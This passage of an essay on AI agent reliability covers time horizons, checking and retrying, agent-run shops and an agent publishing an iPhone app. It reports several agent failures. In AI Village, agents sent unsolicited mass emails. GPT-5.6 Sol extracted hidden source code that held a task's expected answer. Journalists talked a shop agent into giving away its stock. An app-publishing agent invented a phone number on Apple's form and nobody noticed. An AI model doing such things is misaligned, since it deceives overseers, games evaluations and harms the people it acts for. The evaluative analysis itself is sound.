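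The gap seems wider for real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with company data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from a general index of AI capabilities, Naam puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for work inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

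The comparison is rough, because if a fifth of the tasks people give an agent are impossible or badly described, its 80% horizon is zero however good it is. But other evidence supports the conclusion that real tasks are harder to complete reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

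### Retrying, and knowing when it won't help

The gap between the two horizons shows how much shorter a user's tasks must be for the agent to complete them more reliably. The agent could instead improve its reliability on the same task by checking its steps and retrying those that fail. If a task has five steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 33% of the time without checks. If it can tell whether each step worked and retry a failed step once, it succeeds 82% of the time with only 20% more work on average.

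Checking and retrying works only if mistakes are reversible, the check is accurate and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's data suggest that the last condition often fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its overall success rate would be 50%, and retries could raise it to at most 67%. If it could recognise and decline the tasks it always fails, it would succeed on 75% of the tasks it attempted, without retries.

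Agents have been poor at recognising their limits. In 2025, agents in AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and real-world goals, often misjudged their abilities, invented facts and got stuck in loops, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Some tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which nobody can take back. The agents of late 2025 were notably better in these respects.

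*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training helps agents mainly by improving their ability to carry long tasks through and recover from errors, not by making single steps consistently better. A good pinball player works the same way, so this is evidence for the pessimists' reply. But the trained agents had learned to use spare turns, and someone else set the number of turns. When they had fewer, their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

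More checking doesn't always add margin. *RTPO* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics and web searches. Before reinforcement learning, the model repeated the same checks because its reasoning was uncertain. Afterwards it used its tools less often, mostly at critical steps of a calculation, and its accuracy rose. ACAS X similarly improved on TCAS, the earlier aircraft collision-avoidance system, by reducing both unnecessary alerts and collision risk.

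High scores can also come from shortcuts. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a success doesn't show whether the agent could do the task reliably when there is no hidden answer to find.

### Running a shop

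A business tests margin more directly, because an owner who runs out of cash or stock can't carry on. In Project Vend, which began in June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. According to a summary by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks, but lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts.

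A second phase, with newer models and more locations, reportedly made a profit every week. Then journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* set out to manipulate the agent and talked it into giving everything away. The weekly profits had shown that it could cope with ordinary customers, whose requests vary but who aren't trying to ruin the shop. Its reserves didn't protect it from people who were trying to, because they could persuade it to hand the reserves over. Andon Labs has since given another agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it also hires human staff.

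### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model work on a computer for long periods. The agent had its own virtual Mac, an email account and access to a developer account. It could ask the researchers for help, but they told it that unnecessary requests would count against it.

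The agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple then took ten days to approve the app, while the agent checked the status every 5 minutes. The whole trial cost about $1,000, most of it for these checks.

Almost none of that spending made the agent safer. A check is useful only if its result might change what the agent does next, and the agent had nothing to do until Apple replied. Checking every 5 minutes for ten days takes 2,880 checks, which cost about 34 cents each if they account for the remaining $975. At OpenClaw's usual interval of 30 minutes and the same price per check, the total would have been about $160, and the agent would still have learned of Apple's decision within half an hour.

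The researchers chose the 5-minute interval. Without being asked, the agent cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by keeping shorter notes and handing the checks to helper programs that didn't need to read its whole history. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400, so the agent must have made these changes early.

The agent skipped the one check that clearly mattered, though it would have taken almost no effort. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the researchers. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found out only when they later read the records. They suggest that the agent may have made up a number because it knew this was a test. The rule about unnecessary requests could also have made it less likely to ask, although the researchers had told it that some requests were fine.

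The table separates the precautions that people supplied from the agent's own decisions.

| Precaution or decision | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two practice runs | Researchers | Revealed faults in the set-up |
| Second program to verify the agent's work | Researchers | The app still had a sound switch that didn't work |
| Status check every 5 minutes | Researchers | Accounted for most of the $1,000 |
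| Permission needed before publishing | Researchers, to meet Apple's rules | The agent waited for approval |
| Cheaper status checks | Agent | Running cost fell by over 90% |
| Asking for help with missing login details | Agent | It then found a key it already had |
| Inventing a phone number | Agent | Nobody noticed until later |

In this trial, people supplied most of the margin, including the safeguard on the final step, releasing the app to the public. The agent saved money on its own initiative and asked for help when it could go no further, but it made up a number to get past the form instead of asking. Nobody can tell from a single run how typical this was, but pass-or-fail training would encourage it, since asking could count against the agent.
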